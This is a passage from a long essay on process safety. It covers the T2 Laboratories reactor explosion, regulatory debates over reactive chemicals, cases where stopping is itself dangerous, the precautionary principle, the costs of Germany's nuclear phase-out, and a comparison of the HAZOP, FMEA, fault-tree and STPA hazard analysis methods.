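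On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. The cooling system depended on a single water supply, with no backup immediately available. The Board couldn't establish which part had failed, but a stuck valve or a pipe blocked by mineral scale would have been enough. T2 did no preventive maintenance and ran such parts until they broke. Without enough cooling, the first reaction heated the mixture until the second began. The reactor burst ten minutes after the call for help. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

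The reactor had a disk that would burst at 400 pounds per square inch to release gas, but T2 had sized it for normal operation. Once the second reaction had started, a relief device of any size at that setting probably would not have saved the reactor. A disk set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch would probably have opened during the first reaction, and the boiling liquid would have carried away enough heat to prevent the second. The owners had little reason to choose the lower setting without knowing about the second reaction. But they could still have installed a backup water supply, because they knew the first reaction needed cooling.

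The 133 larger batches that T2 made before the accident were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. Even if all of them were alike, the calculation for accident-free runs gives only an upper limit of about 2.3% on the chance of an explosion per batch. At three batches a week, a 2% chance would mean about three explosions a year.

### Lists and properties

An alternative to a list is a rule based on a property. In 2002 New Jersey was considering a rule for any process with a heat of reaction of at least 100 calories per gram. It would apply if the company had enough material for an explosion to send a blast wave of a stated strength 100 metres, or to the site boundary if that was closer.

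Heat of reaction is the heat a given amount of material gives off as it reacts. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by ΔT = q/c, where q is the heat of reaction per gram and c is the heat needed to warm one gram by 1 °C. For many organic liquids c is about half a calorie, so a reaction that gives off 100 calories per gram would heat the mixture by about 200 °C. That could easily boil a solvent or start another reaction.

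A rule like this can apply to a mixture that nobody has thought to list. But somebody still has to decide which reaction to measure, and a company that measured only the intended reaction could overlook one like T2's. The Board also warned that the approach might miss cases where an unexpected chemical gets into the mixture.

The Board also considered a rule that would cover a process if expert analysis showed it could cause a catastrophe. This comes closest to regulating the danger itself, but companies would need experts to do the analysis and regulators would need their own to check it. The rule is also somewhat circular, because a company that overlooks a hazard would conclude that the rule doesn't apply. The American policy on dangerous pathogens has a similar weakness, since it relies on scientists to recognise that their own work might fall under it.

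Lists avoid most of these problems. A small company with no chemist can check a name against a list in minutes, and so can an inspector, so the rule is easy to follow and enforce. OSHA's rules covered the chemicals in at least 30% of the Board's incidents, which is a lot for such a simple test. EPA found clear criteria for toxicity and flammability but couldn't identify any inherent property that marks a chemical as reactive, so it listed none for reactivity. It also believes the law requires it to list substances individually.

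In 1996 the main American chemical and petroleum associations also told OSHA that the unions' proposals would greatly increase costs, especially for small businesses, without substantial benefits. The concern about costs is reasonable, but T2 was a small business, and its owners especially needed someone to make them do the analysis.

Accidents also happen with listed chemicals. In 1999, an explosion involving a chemical on OSHA's list killed five people at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania. The company knew the chemical was hazardous but didn't evaluate the hazard adequately. A list is probably most useful as a minimum, supplemented by a test based on heat or gas production to cover the mixtures it omits. The Board thought lists alone were inadequate and suggested criteria of this kind.

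### What the regulators did

In 2002, the Board recommended that OSHA cover dangerous combinations and process conditions. OSHA had already considered changing its rules after the Napp accident, but dropped the idea in December 2001. Its head, John Henshaw, indicated that he wouldn't accept the new recommendation either, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*. OSHA would instead issue guidance and rely on its general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. To use the clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognized the danger. That would be difficult in a case like T2's, where the owners probably didn't know about the second reaction and the Board found nothing published about it.

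EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives Unacceptable* reported that the Board had never before given the agency that label. The Board also made a more modest recommendation, that OSHA record reactive incidents. OSHA refused at first, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*, but CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2021) shows that the Board closed the recommendation as acceptable in October 2021. By 2009, EPA also required companies to report reactive incidents.

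In December 2020 a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia, killing a worker and releasing chlorine. The Board found that the companies hadn't properly assessed how the material would behave when heated, and again criticised the lack of federal coverage, which still hadn't been fixed. It issued an updated version of its 2002 recommendation in July 2023, and CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists the initial status as open, awaiting a response.

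In 2026 the White House proposed, for the second year in a row, to end the Board's funding, arguing that it duplicates the work of other agencies. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, disagrees in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), saying that OSHA and EPA mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the Board can look for causes that no rule covers. Neither agency's process safety rules applied to T2's process, so a search for violations of them would have found none. Earlier in the year, the Board had warned that the administration's rollback of EPA's rules would be "a significant step backwards". In June a House committee approved $14 million for the Board for 2027, in line with its 2026 funding, but KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)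 noted that the full House, the Senate and the president still had to agree.

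## When is stopping or doing nothing itself dangerous?

When the operator at T2 reported a cooling problem, the company could no longer avoid the danger by stopping work, because the chemicals were already in the reactor and kept heating up. A safe state is one in which people can leave a system unattended without harm, and the plant had none within reach. A chemist with an open flask of ether can reach a safe state in seconds by sealing the flask and putting it away. Other systems take days or years to reach one, and somebody has to keep working until they do.

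### Reactors and runways

A nuclear reactor gets most of its heat from splitting atoms. Control rods can stop this within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on producing heat, known as decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day, and Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives similar figures. For a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 10 megawatts, enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. Without enough cooling, the fuel eventually melts, according to *Calculation Of Decay Heat*, a training text. Fuel recently removed from a reactor also needs cooling.

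When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators supplied power until a tsunami disabled them less than an hour later. Fission had already stopped, but the fuel still needed cooling. The operators couldn't keep it cool, and it melted in all three reactors over the following days. STPA, a method of hazard analysis, accounts for such cases by counting a needed action that nobody takes among the ways a system can cause harm.

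During a plane's take-off, stopping is safe at first and becomes dangerous within seconds. Before each take-off the crew looks up a speed called V1. For a plane as heavy as the runway allows, this is the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway, according to the *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. It is also the lowest speed at which the plane can lose an engine, carry on and be 35 feet up by the runway's end. People often call V1 the decision speed, but the FAA considers this misleading because the pilot must have decided by the time the plane reaches it. A heavy plane near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet every second, so even a short delay uses up a lot of runway.

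Western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs by the end of 2003, and the FAA estimates that pilots abandoned 143,000 of them. It counts 97 cases in which the plane then ran off the runway in an accident or serious incident, and the accidents killed more than 400 people. In 55% of these cases the pilot began to stop above V1, the decision speed, and in about 52% the plane could probably have taken off safely.

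Most rejected take-offs are harmless, since over three quarters begin at 80 knots or less. About 2%, or roughly 2,900, began above 120 knots. If all 97 overruns came from that group, about 1 in 30 of those fast rejections ended in an overrun. There is no matching figure for take-offs that continued despite a fault, because airlines rarely report those flights outside the company. But the FAA found virtually no commercial flight in which the crew chose to continue and the plane then couldn't fly.

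The FAA therefore tells pilots not to reject a take-off above V1 unless they have reason to think the plane is unsafe or unable to fly. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a 2017 accident in which this exception applied. The crew of an MD-83 rightly stopped above V1 because the plane wouldn't leave the ground. Its elevator, the control surface that raises the nose, was jammed. Pilots have only seconds to decide, and they can follow a simple rule because other people worked out beforehand when stopping would be dangerous. An experimenter whose equipment can't stop safely at every stage needs to do the same before starting.

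### Trials and trade-offs

Policymakers can also make people less safe by forbidding an activity. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He criticised rules that allow a trial only if its supporters can first show that it will do no harm. Often the trial is the only way to get that evidence, so these rules prevent people from finding out whether the activity is safe.

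Wildavsky also thought that the same activity can often both endanger and protect people. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week. Somebody who looked only at deaths during exercise might ban jogging and cause more heart attacks. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm, when people can't predict what will go wrong, but he accepted that anticipation, or preventing harm in advance, works better when they can predict a danger and know how to prevent it.

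This is a good argument for small trials, but it assumes that people will survive their errors and learn from them. They might not survive a trial that released a mirror bacterium, and T2's owners failed to learn from their early batches that overheated.

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure creates or increases. A countervailing risk may be of the same kind as the target risk or a different kind, and may fall on the same people or on others. CFC refrigerants changed both the kind of risk and who bore it, replacing a household's risk of fire or poisoning with damage to everybody's atmosphere. Graham and Wiener recommend comparing the two risks and looking for measures that reduce both. Keeping a smaller stock of a dangerous chemical can do this, if it doesn't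 mean more deliveries.

Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that analysts look for the harmful side effects of regulation and neglect the helpful ones. For example, a rule against one pollutant may also reduce others. The objection seems right, but Graham and Wiener's method can accommodate it by counting the helpful effects too.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

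The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms, and much of the argument about it comes from people defending one form and attacking the other. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify which measures they should take.

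A strong form of the precautionary principle requires action. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, people should take precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. Those proposing the activity carry the burden of proof. The most demanding versions require precautions against any possible harm, whatever the cost.

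Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a government must prevent any activity that might cause serious harm. Nuclear power might, so the government must close its reactors. But closing them might mean burning more coal, which might also cause serious harm, so it must not close them. Doing nothing is forbidden for the same reason. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, particularly when they can easily recall a disaster, and overlook others.

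Per Sandin and four colleagues replied in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that people should apply the principle to precautions as well as to the original activity. They added that a sensible version can require a certain strength of evidence before a conceivable harm counts as a reason to act. This requirement removes many of the conflicts, but two options might still both pose well-supported threats.

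In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel argues that people have to specify how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it they need, to justify a precaution. They may then take a precaution only if it doesn't itself threaten a harm that meets the same two thresholds. If several precautions pass, they should prefer the one with the lowest cost.

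If the thresholds are a global catastrophe and a plausible mechanism for causing it, Steel's version rules out making mirror bacteria. It allows a halt, because nobody has described a plausible catastrophe that would follow from not having the bacteria. Its answer on pandemic viruses is less clear, because it depends on how much the experiments help people prepare for natural outbreaks.

Steel therefore seems to have answered the charge that precaution forbids everything, although his version of the precautionary principle requires people to examine the dangers of both acting and abstaining. Sunstein would welcome that requirement, and he also supports a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They disagree more about ordinary risks, where Sunstein would rather weigh costs and benefits.

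### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's nuclear phase-out is an unusually well-measured case. After Fukushima, the country closed eight of its 17 reactors at once, and two more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if those ten had kept running.

They used a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They then made two sets of predictions for 2010 to 2017, one with the phase-out and one in which the closed reactors still ran at about 80% of capacity. The phase-out cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, and hard coal replaced more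 than half of it. Most of the rest came from imports, gas and lignite, a low-grade coal.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year by converting the extra fuel into pollution using reported emission rates, then applying published estimates of the harm done by pollution from different locations. An infographic by Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives the totals behind this figure as roughly 8,550 deaths a year with the phase-out and 7,400 without it. Valued at $7.9 million each, the extra deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of $12.2 billion a year.

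The direction of the result is more certain than its size. On data not used to fit it, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in yearly output, which matters more here. But when Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead, the estimated cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion, perhaps partly because they counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022) puts the total social cost at €3–8 billion a year.

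Other estimates differ just as widely. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) attribute a total of 5,800 deaths to the closures, or about 450 a year if the deaths occurred between 2011 and 2023. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates 19,200 deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, or nearly 1,500 a year.

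The main difficulty is that nobody can observe a Germany that kept its reactors. That Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms, in which case the phase-out deserves some credit for the extra ones. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* compares Germany with a weighted average of other countries. It reports higher carbon dioxide emissions after the phase-out, but the gap had disappeared by 2023 as German renewables grew faster. Renuart and Li (2025), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany’s nuclear shutdown*, make a similar comparison that includes air pollutants and find that the shutdown worsened air pollution.

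Jarvis and colleagues tested the objection by assuming that Germany would have had 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power without the phase-out. Under that assumption, the annual cost of the phase-out fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says the result also holds in data up to 2019. Renewables closed the gap in 2023, but by then people had already breathed the pollution. The deaths came from coal, though, so a country that closed its coal plants first would get a different result.

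Closing reactors also prevents accidents. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay off. Over 21 years the phase-out would cost about $250 billion, and a high estimate of Fukushima's cost is $750 billion, so the chance of an accident that size in that period would have to be about a third. They cite an estimate of a 50% chance of an accident at least as large as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if its reactors were as risky as average, the German chance over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even with the journal article's lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, the break-even chance would be around 10%.

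Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a very risk-averse government might still prefer the phase-out. They suspect it is also popular because people can trace the victims of a nuclear accident to a reactor but can't trace a death from air pollution to one power plant. They also cite research finding that nuclear closures in Japan after Fukushima raised electricity prices, so people used less power and more of them died in very cold weather.

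### When an experiment prevents later accidents

The same comparison works for a single experiment. Suppose 20 plants will run a chemical process for ten years, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of an explosion that kills four people. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 10 × 0.005 × 4 = 4. A company could test what happens when the process overheats, but the test has a 2% chance of an accident that kills five people, which adds 0.1 expected deaths.

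Let L be the deaths expected later if nobody does the test, r the share of those deaths that the result would prevent, p the chance of an accident during the test, and H the number of people the accident would kill. Expected deaths are L without the test and pH + (1 − r)L with it, so the test reduces expected deaths if pH is less than rL.

| Deaths if the test goes wrong (H) | Share of later deaths prevented (r) | Expected deaths with the test | Expected deaths without it |
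|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.06 | 4 |
| 500 | 50% | 12 | 4 |
| 500 | 100% | 10 | 4 |

If an accident would kill five people, the test is worth doing as long as it prevents more than 2.5% of the later deaths. Tripling the chance of an accident raises that threshold only to 7.5%. But a test can't prevent more than 100% of the later deaths, so at the original chance of an accident, no result could justify a test whose accident would kill more than 200 people. The size of the worst accident usually decides whether a test is worth doing, because it can range from one injured chemist to a pandemic. Experimenters can often reduce it. A laboratory could look for a reaction like T2's by heating a small sample in a strong vessel, and learn much of what a full-size test would show.

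The calculation assumes that nobody else will do the test. If others will do it anyway, abstaining prevents less harm, which is also why some people argue that a lone AI developer gains little by pausing. A new experiment also has no accident record from which to estimate p or H, so someone has to work out how the test could go wrong and how far the harm could spread.

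## How does a hazard analysis model the way harm comes about?

Engineers have several systematic ways to work out how an activity could go wrong, and they differ mainly in where the analyst starts. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from departures from the plan. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a broken part, and a fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and computers give while they run the system. Each method produces a hazard model, an account of how harm comes about, and people can check a plan against that model.

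To see the differences on a single piece of equipment, suppose a company makes a chemical in a steel vessel. The operator heats ingredient A in a solvent to 80 °C, and an electric pump then adds ingredient B over two hours. The two ingredients react and give off heat. A second electric pump pushes cold water through a jacket around the vessel, and a computer holds the mixture at 80 °C by reading a thermometer and adjusting a valve on the water pipe. If the mixture reaches 100 °C, an alarm sounds and the operator presses a button. The button starts a third electric pump, which injects the quench, a cold liquid that stops the reaction. At 120 °C the mixture begins to decompose, and the vessel bursts soon afterwards.

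### HAZOP

A HAZOP team goes through a design one section at a time and writes down what each section should do. The team then combines a standard set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. Each combination that makes sense is a possible deviation. The team looks for each deviation's causes and consequences and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough.

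The method grew out of a 1963 study at ICI, where Kletz later advised on safety. Three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a phenol plant. At first they looked for alternatives to the design, but later they looked for deviations from it.

Applied to the cooling water and the feed of ingredient B, the four guide words might give this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow |
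|---|---|---|
| No cooling flow | The pump stops or the valve sticks shut | The temperature climbs and the operator needs the quench |
| Less cooling flow | Mineral scale narrows the pipe | The jacket can't keep up when the reaction is fastest |
| More cooling flow | The valve sticks open | The mixture gets too cold, and B builds up without reacting |
| Something other than water in the jacket | Air gets in during maintenance | The pump runs, but the jacket removes little heat |
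| No feed | The tank of B is empty | The reaction stops, and the operator may later add B too fast to catch up |
| More feed | The pump runs too fast | The reaction gives off heat faster than the jacket removes it |
| Less feed | A filter clogs | The run takes longer |
| Something other than B | The operator connects the wrong drum | An unknown reaction |

The danger from too much cooling is less obvious than most of these. A and B react slowly in a cold mixture, so B accumulates while the pump keeps adding it. If the operator then notices the low temperature and warms the mixture back to 80 °C, the accumulated B can react all at once. Suppose reacting the full amount of B would heat the mixture by 160 °C if no heat escaped. If a fraction f of it has accumulated, the mixture could reach 80 + 160f °C, so a quarter of the B is enough to reach 120 °C. An engineer who thought of cooling purely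 as protection might never look for this danger. The company could prevent it by having the computer stop the feed whenever the mixture is below 75 °C.

The guide words only prompt people to use what they already know. Connecting the wrong supply is roughly the mistake that killed the driver at the Michigan leather company, but the phrase "something other than B" won't help a team much unless someone on it knows what else the company keeps in similar drums. The table is also vague about the valve, which can fail in more ways than sticking open or shut.

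### FMEA

In an FMEA, an engineer takes one component at a time, lists its failure modes (the ways it can fail) and follows each one forward to its effect on the system. The list for the cooling valve might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect on the run | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks shut | No cooling | The temperature climbs soon after the feed starts |
| Sticks fully open | Too much cooling, so B accumulates | The temperature falls below 80 °C |
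| Sticks a third of the way open | Enough cooling at first, too little later | Nothing until the reaction is at its fastest |
| Leaks | Less water reaches the jacket | Water on the floor |
| Sends the wrong position to the screen | None while the valve itself works | Nothing, even if the valve later sticks shut |

A valve that sticks a third of the way open may be worse than one that sticks shut, because the operator discovers the problem when there is least time to respond. An engineer who has to list every failure mode of the valve is more likely to identify this case than a HAZOP team, although the team could find it too.

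An FMEA can also include probabilities. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA guide (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure disabled the system, the chance of losing it would be at most 2 in 1,000. But 90% of failures just take one amplifier out of the circuit, and the other keeps working. The remaining 10% could disable the system, so the chance of losing it to a single failure falls to 2 in 10,000. Half of that 10% consists of miscellaneous failure modes whose effects nobody has worked out, which the handbook counts as critical to be cautious.

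For the vessel, the most useful entry is probably the one for the quench pump. If this pump seizes, an ordinary run is unaffected, so the engineer has to write "no effect" beside it, and nobody would notice the fault until they needed the quench. A HAZOP team that concentrated on cooling and feed could easily overlook this, although the remedy is simply to test the pump before each run.

FMEA's main weakness is that it considers one fault at a time. If a cooling valve sticks or a quench pump seizes, the other system can still keep the vessel from bursting, so the engineer might record both faults as non-critical even though together they could burst it. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 failure modes make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a table for pairs of failures, but it is feasible only for systems with few redundant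 components. They also warn that an FMEA is futile if it becomes an exercise in filling in forms.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Starting from the accident avoids much of this work, because the analyst follows only the combinations that lead to it. In a fault tree, the analyst names one undesired outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its immediate causes, then to the causes of those. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend very small steps. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumped straight to a burst pipe outside the house could overlook the causes in between.

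Two kinds of gate connect causes to effects. With an AND gate, the effect happens only if all the causes do. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. A small tree for the vessel, with a burst as the top event, has three gates:

- The vessel bursts if the cooling fails AND the quench fails.
- The cooling fails if it has a fault of its own (C) OR the power fails (P).
- The quench fails if it has a fault of its own (Q) OR the power fails (P).

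A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. Here the top event requires (C or P) and (Q or P), which gives four combinations: C with Q, C with P, P with Q, and P alone. Since P is enough by itself, the combinations that add C or Q to it are not minimal. The minimal cut sets are therefore C with Q, and P alone.

The second of these makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose the cooling has a fault of its own in 0.01 of runs and the quench has one in 0.02. If these faults are independent and the power never fails, both systems fail in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of runs, or 1 in 5,000. Now suppose the power fails in 0.001 of runs. Adding the two cut sets gives 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012, six times the earlier figure. (This double-counts the runs in which both cut sets occur, but they are only 0.0000002 of the total.) At 100 runs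 a year, the company should expect a burst about once in eight years instead of once in 50.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent. It also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the design | Chance of a burst per run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 |
| Halve the cooling system's own faults | 0.0011 |
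| Add a second quench system, as reliable as the first, on the same power supply | 0.0010 |
| Put the quench tank above the vessel, so that the liquid runs in without power | 0.0002 |

With a second quench system, cooling and both quenches would fail together through faults of their own in only 0.000004 of runs. But adding equipment on the same supply cannot bring the total below 0.001. Moving the tank is probably cheaper and works much better, provided the operator can open the valve by hand.

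The pumps could also fail together for reasons other than a loss of power. If all three are the same model, one manufacturing defect could affect them all, and one technician could make the same mistake on each. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore advise analysts to look for minimal cut sets made up of identical parts. An accident can also disable the equipment that should limit it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a battery malfunction on an airliner in 2013. The plane had fans and valves to carry smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them. The manufacturer had expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned in two weeks.

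The probability of a common cause is often the hardest to find. A company that does 100 runs a year would expect the power to fail during a run only once in ten years, so it could easily have good records of pump repairs but no record of a power failure during a run, which is the event that matters most.

Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Calculating probabilities has since become one of the main uses of fault trees, partly because usually only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute much to the total probability of failure, and managers can concentrate on those.

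A fault tree covers one top event and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. The tree for a burst vessel leaves out harm to anyone who breathes in vapour from a leaking seal. It also has a single box for everything other than power failure that could go wrong with the quench, including operator error.

### STPA

STPA models an operator's decisions in much more detail. Nancy Leveson developed it as an alternative to methods that focus mainly on failures, and it has four steps.

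The first step is to list the losses that people want to prevent, here injuries, damage to the plant and a ruined batch. The analyst then lists the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two are enough for the vessel:

- H1: The mixture gets hotter than 100 °C.
- H2: Hot liquid or vapour escapes.

A broken cooling pump doesn't belong on this list because it is only one cause of H1, and people who start with one cause tend to overlook the others. A vessel full of reacting chemicals doesn't belong either, since the company can't make its product without one. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the mixture must not get hotter than 100 °C".

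In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. The vessel's control structure also fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | Tells the operator when to start and which procedure to follow | The operator's reports |
| Operator | Enters the recipe, stops the feed in an emergency, starts and stops the quench | Temperature and valve position on a screen, and the alarm |
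| Computer | Adjusts the cooling valve, runs the feed pump | One thermometer |

Each controller relies on a process model, which is what the operator believes or the computer has stored about the vessel. If the model is wrong, a sensible decision can be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the structure can make a flaw obvious. Here, the flaw is that the operator has no way to tell whether the quench liquid is flowing after pressing the button.

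The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

| Type | Example with the quench | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator doesn't start the quench when the mixture passes 100 °C | H1 |
| Provided when harmful | The operator starts the quench when the vessel is too full to hold it | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator starts the quench before stopping the feed, so more B keeps arriving | H1 |
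| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator stops the quench when the temperature first dips, and the reaction starts again | H1 |

Late in the run, the vessel contains nearly all of the B and may not have room for the quench as well, so adding the quench could overfill it. The FMEA and the fault tree treated the quench only as a safeguard, so neither included a case in which it works perfectly and causes the accident.

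Context matters because the same command can be essential at one moment and dangerous at another. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must act after landing but not during a normal take-off, when braking above V1 could send the plane off the runway.

A hazard analysis treats not acting like any other action. The analyst describes when it would be dangerous, links it to a hazard, looks for reasons why it might happen and writes a rule to prevent it, such as "the operator must start the quench within 30 seconds of the alarm". The danger of not acting can be hard to remember during an emergency, when doing nothing can feel like the neutral choice. While an operator waits for permission, calls a meeting or looks for the fault, the quench has not started and the mixture keeps getting hotter.

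Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, which seems right as a classification. People either give a command or don't, and if they do, the command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But a complete set of types doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of every context. An analyst would find the overfull vessel only by asking how much liquid is in it late in the run.

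The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. There are many possible reasons why the operator might not start the quench in time:

- The operator is away from the desk.
- The procedure requires a phone call to the shift manager first.
- The screen shows the cooling valve as open, so the operator believes that the cooling is working. In fact the screen shows only what the computer told the valve to do.
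- The mixture isn't circulating properly and the thermometer is in a cool part of it, so the alarm doesn't sound.

The analyst also has to consider commands that are given correctly but have no effect. For instance, a loose wire could stop the quench pump from starting, and the operator would have no feedback showing that it had failed to start. This step seems to be the hardest for beginners. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

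STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. The analyst lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard would probably catch it, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. This keeps the analyst from dismissing a danger too early, but it leaves the company with a long list, including both the shared power supply and the phone call to the manager, and little guidance on what to fix first. The fault tree is more useful for deciding that, since it shows that moving the quench tank would remove about five sixths of the risk the tree covers.

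### When nothing breaks

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that the older methods treat an accident as a chain of events, most of them failures of parts or people, and that this model no longer fits many systems. Under that model, engineers prevent accidents by making the parts more reliable or adding backups, but an accident can also happen when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

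Her example is a chemical reactor in England that closely resembles the invented vessel. A computer controlled the flow of cooling water and of catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred in the plant. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, as specified. But it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air through the relief valve.

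More reliable parts wouldn't have prevented this, because the danger came from how the parts worked together. Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. An engineer can test whether a valve meets its specification, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to. Leveson and Thomas give a less serious example from Washington state's ferries. To prevent theft, a rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The movement of the ferries triggered the device, and the drivers were stuck until tow trucks arrived.

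Backups can cause problems of their own. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that an error in one wouldn't be fatal. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system added to manage the two versions, not from the control software itself.

Leveson also thinks the starting point of a chain of events is arbitrary. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R", which selected a different beacon and turned the plane towards mountains. The cause could be pilot error or a fault in the navigation computer, the charts, the airline's training or the international standards for naming beacons. Each explanation fits the same sequence of events. Leveson accepts the theory that the water at Bhopal came from pipe washing, but doubts that the washing explains much. The company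 had cut maintenance and staff and stopped refrigerating the chemical, so she thinks some other small error would eventually have caused a disaster, which seems plausible.

Leveson calls her alternative STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, accidents happen when the constraints that keep a system safe aren't adequately enforced. A broken part can cause this, but so can missing feedback, a bad instruction to a programmer, or a manager who gradually cuts maintenance. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that the older model worked for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past.

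People who use failure-based methods have a reasonable answer to part of this. Two years before Leveson's paper, Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguished a failure from a fault. If a drawbridge rises at the wrong moment because the operator gave the command, the bridge hasn't failed, but its position is still a fault and belongs in the fault tree. They also include human and software errors among the causes. An analyst could therefore put "the computer holds the cooling water at a low rate just after the catalyst goes in" in a fault tree.

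Thinking of it is harder, because an analyst who looks for things that might fail has no particular reason to examine an instruction that works as intended. Leveson complains that many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which doesn't specify what the software might do. In an STPA, the analyst has to consider what would happen if the computer didn't increase the cooling when the reaction sped up, and that leads fairly directly to the programmers' instruction. A HAZOP team might also find it while looking for causes of "less cooling flow", if a member knew how the computer handled faults. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did and much more, but they are promoting their own method.

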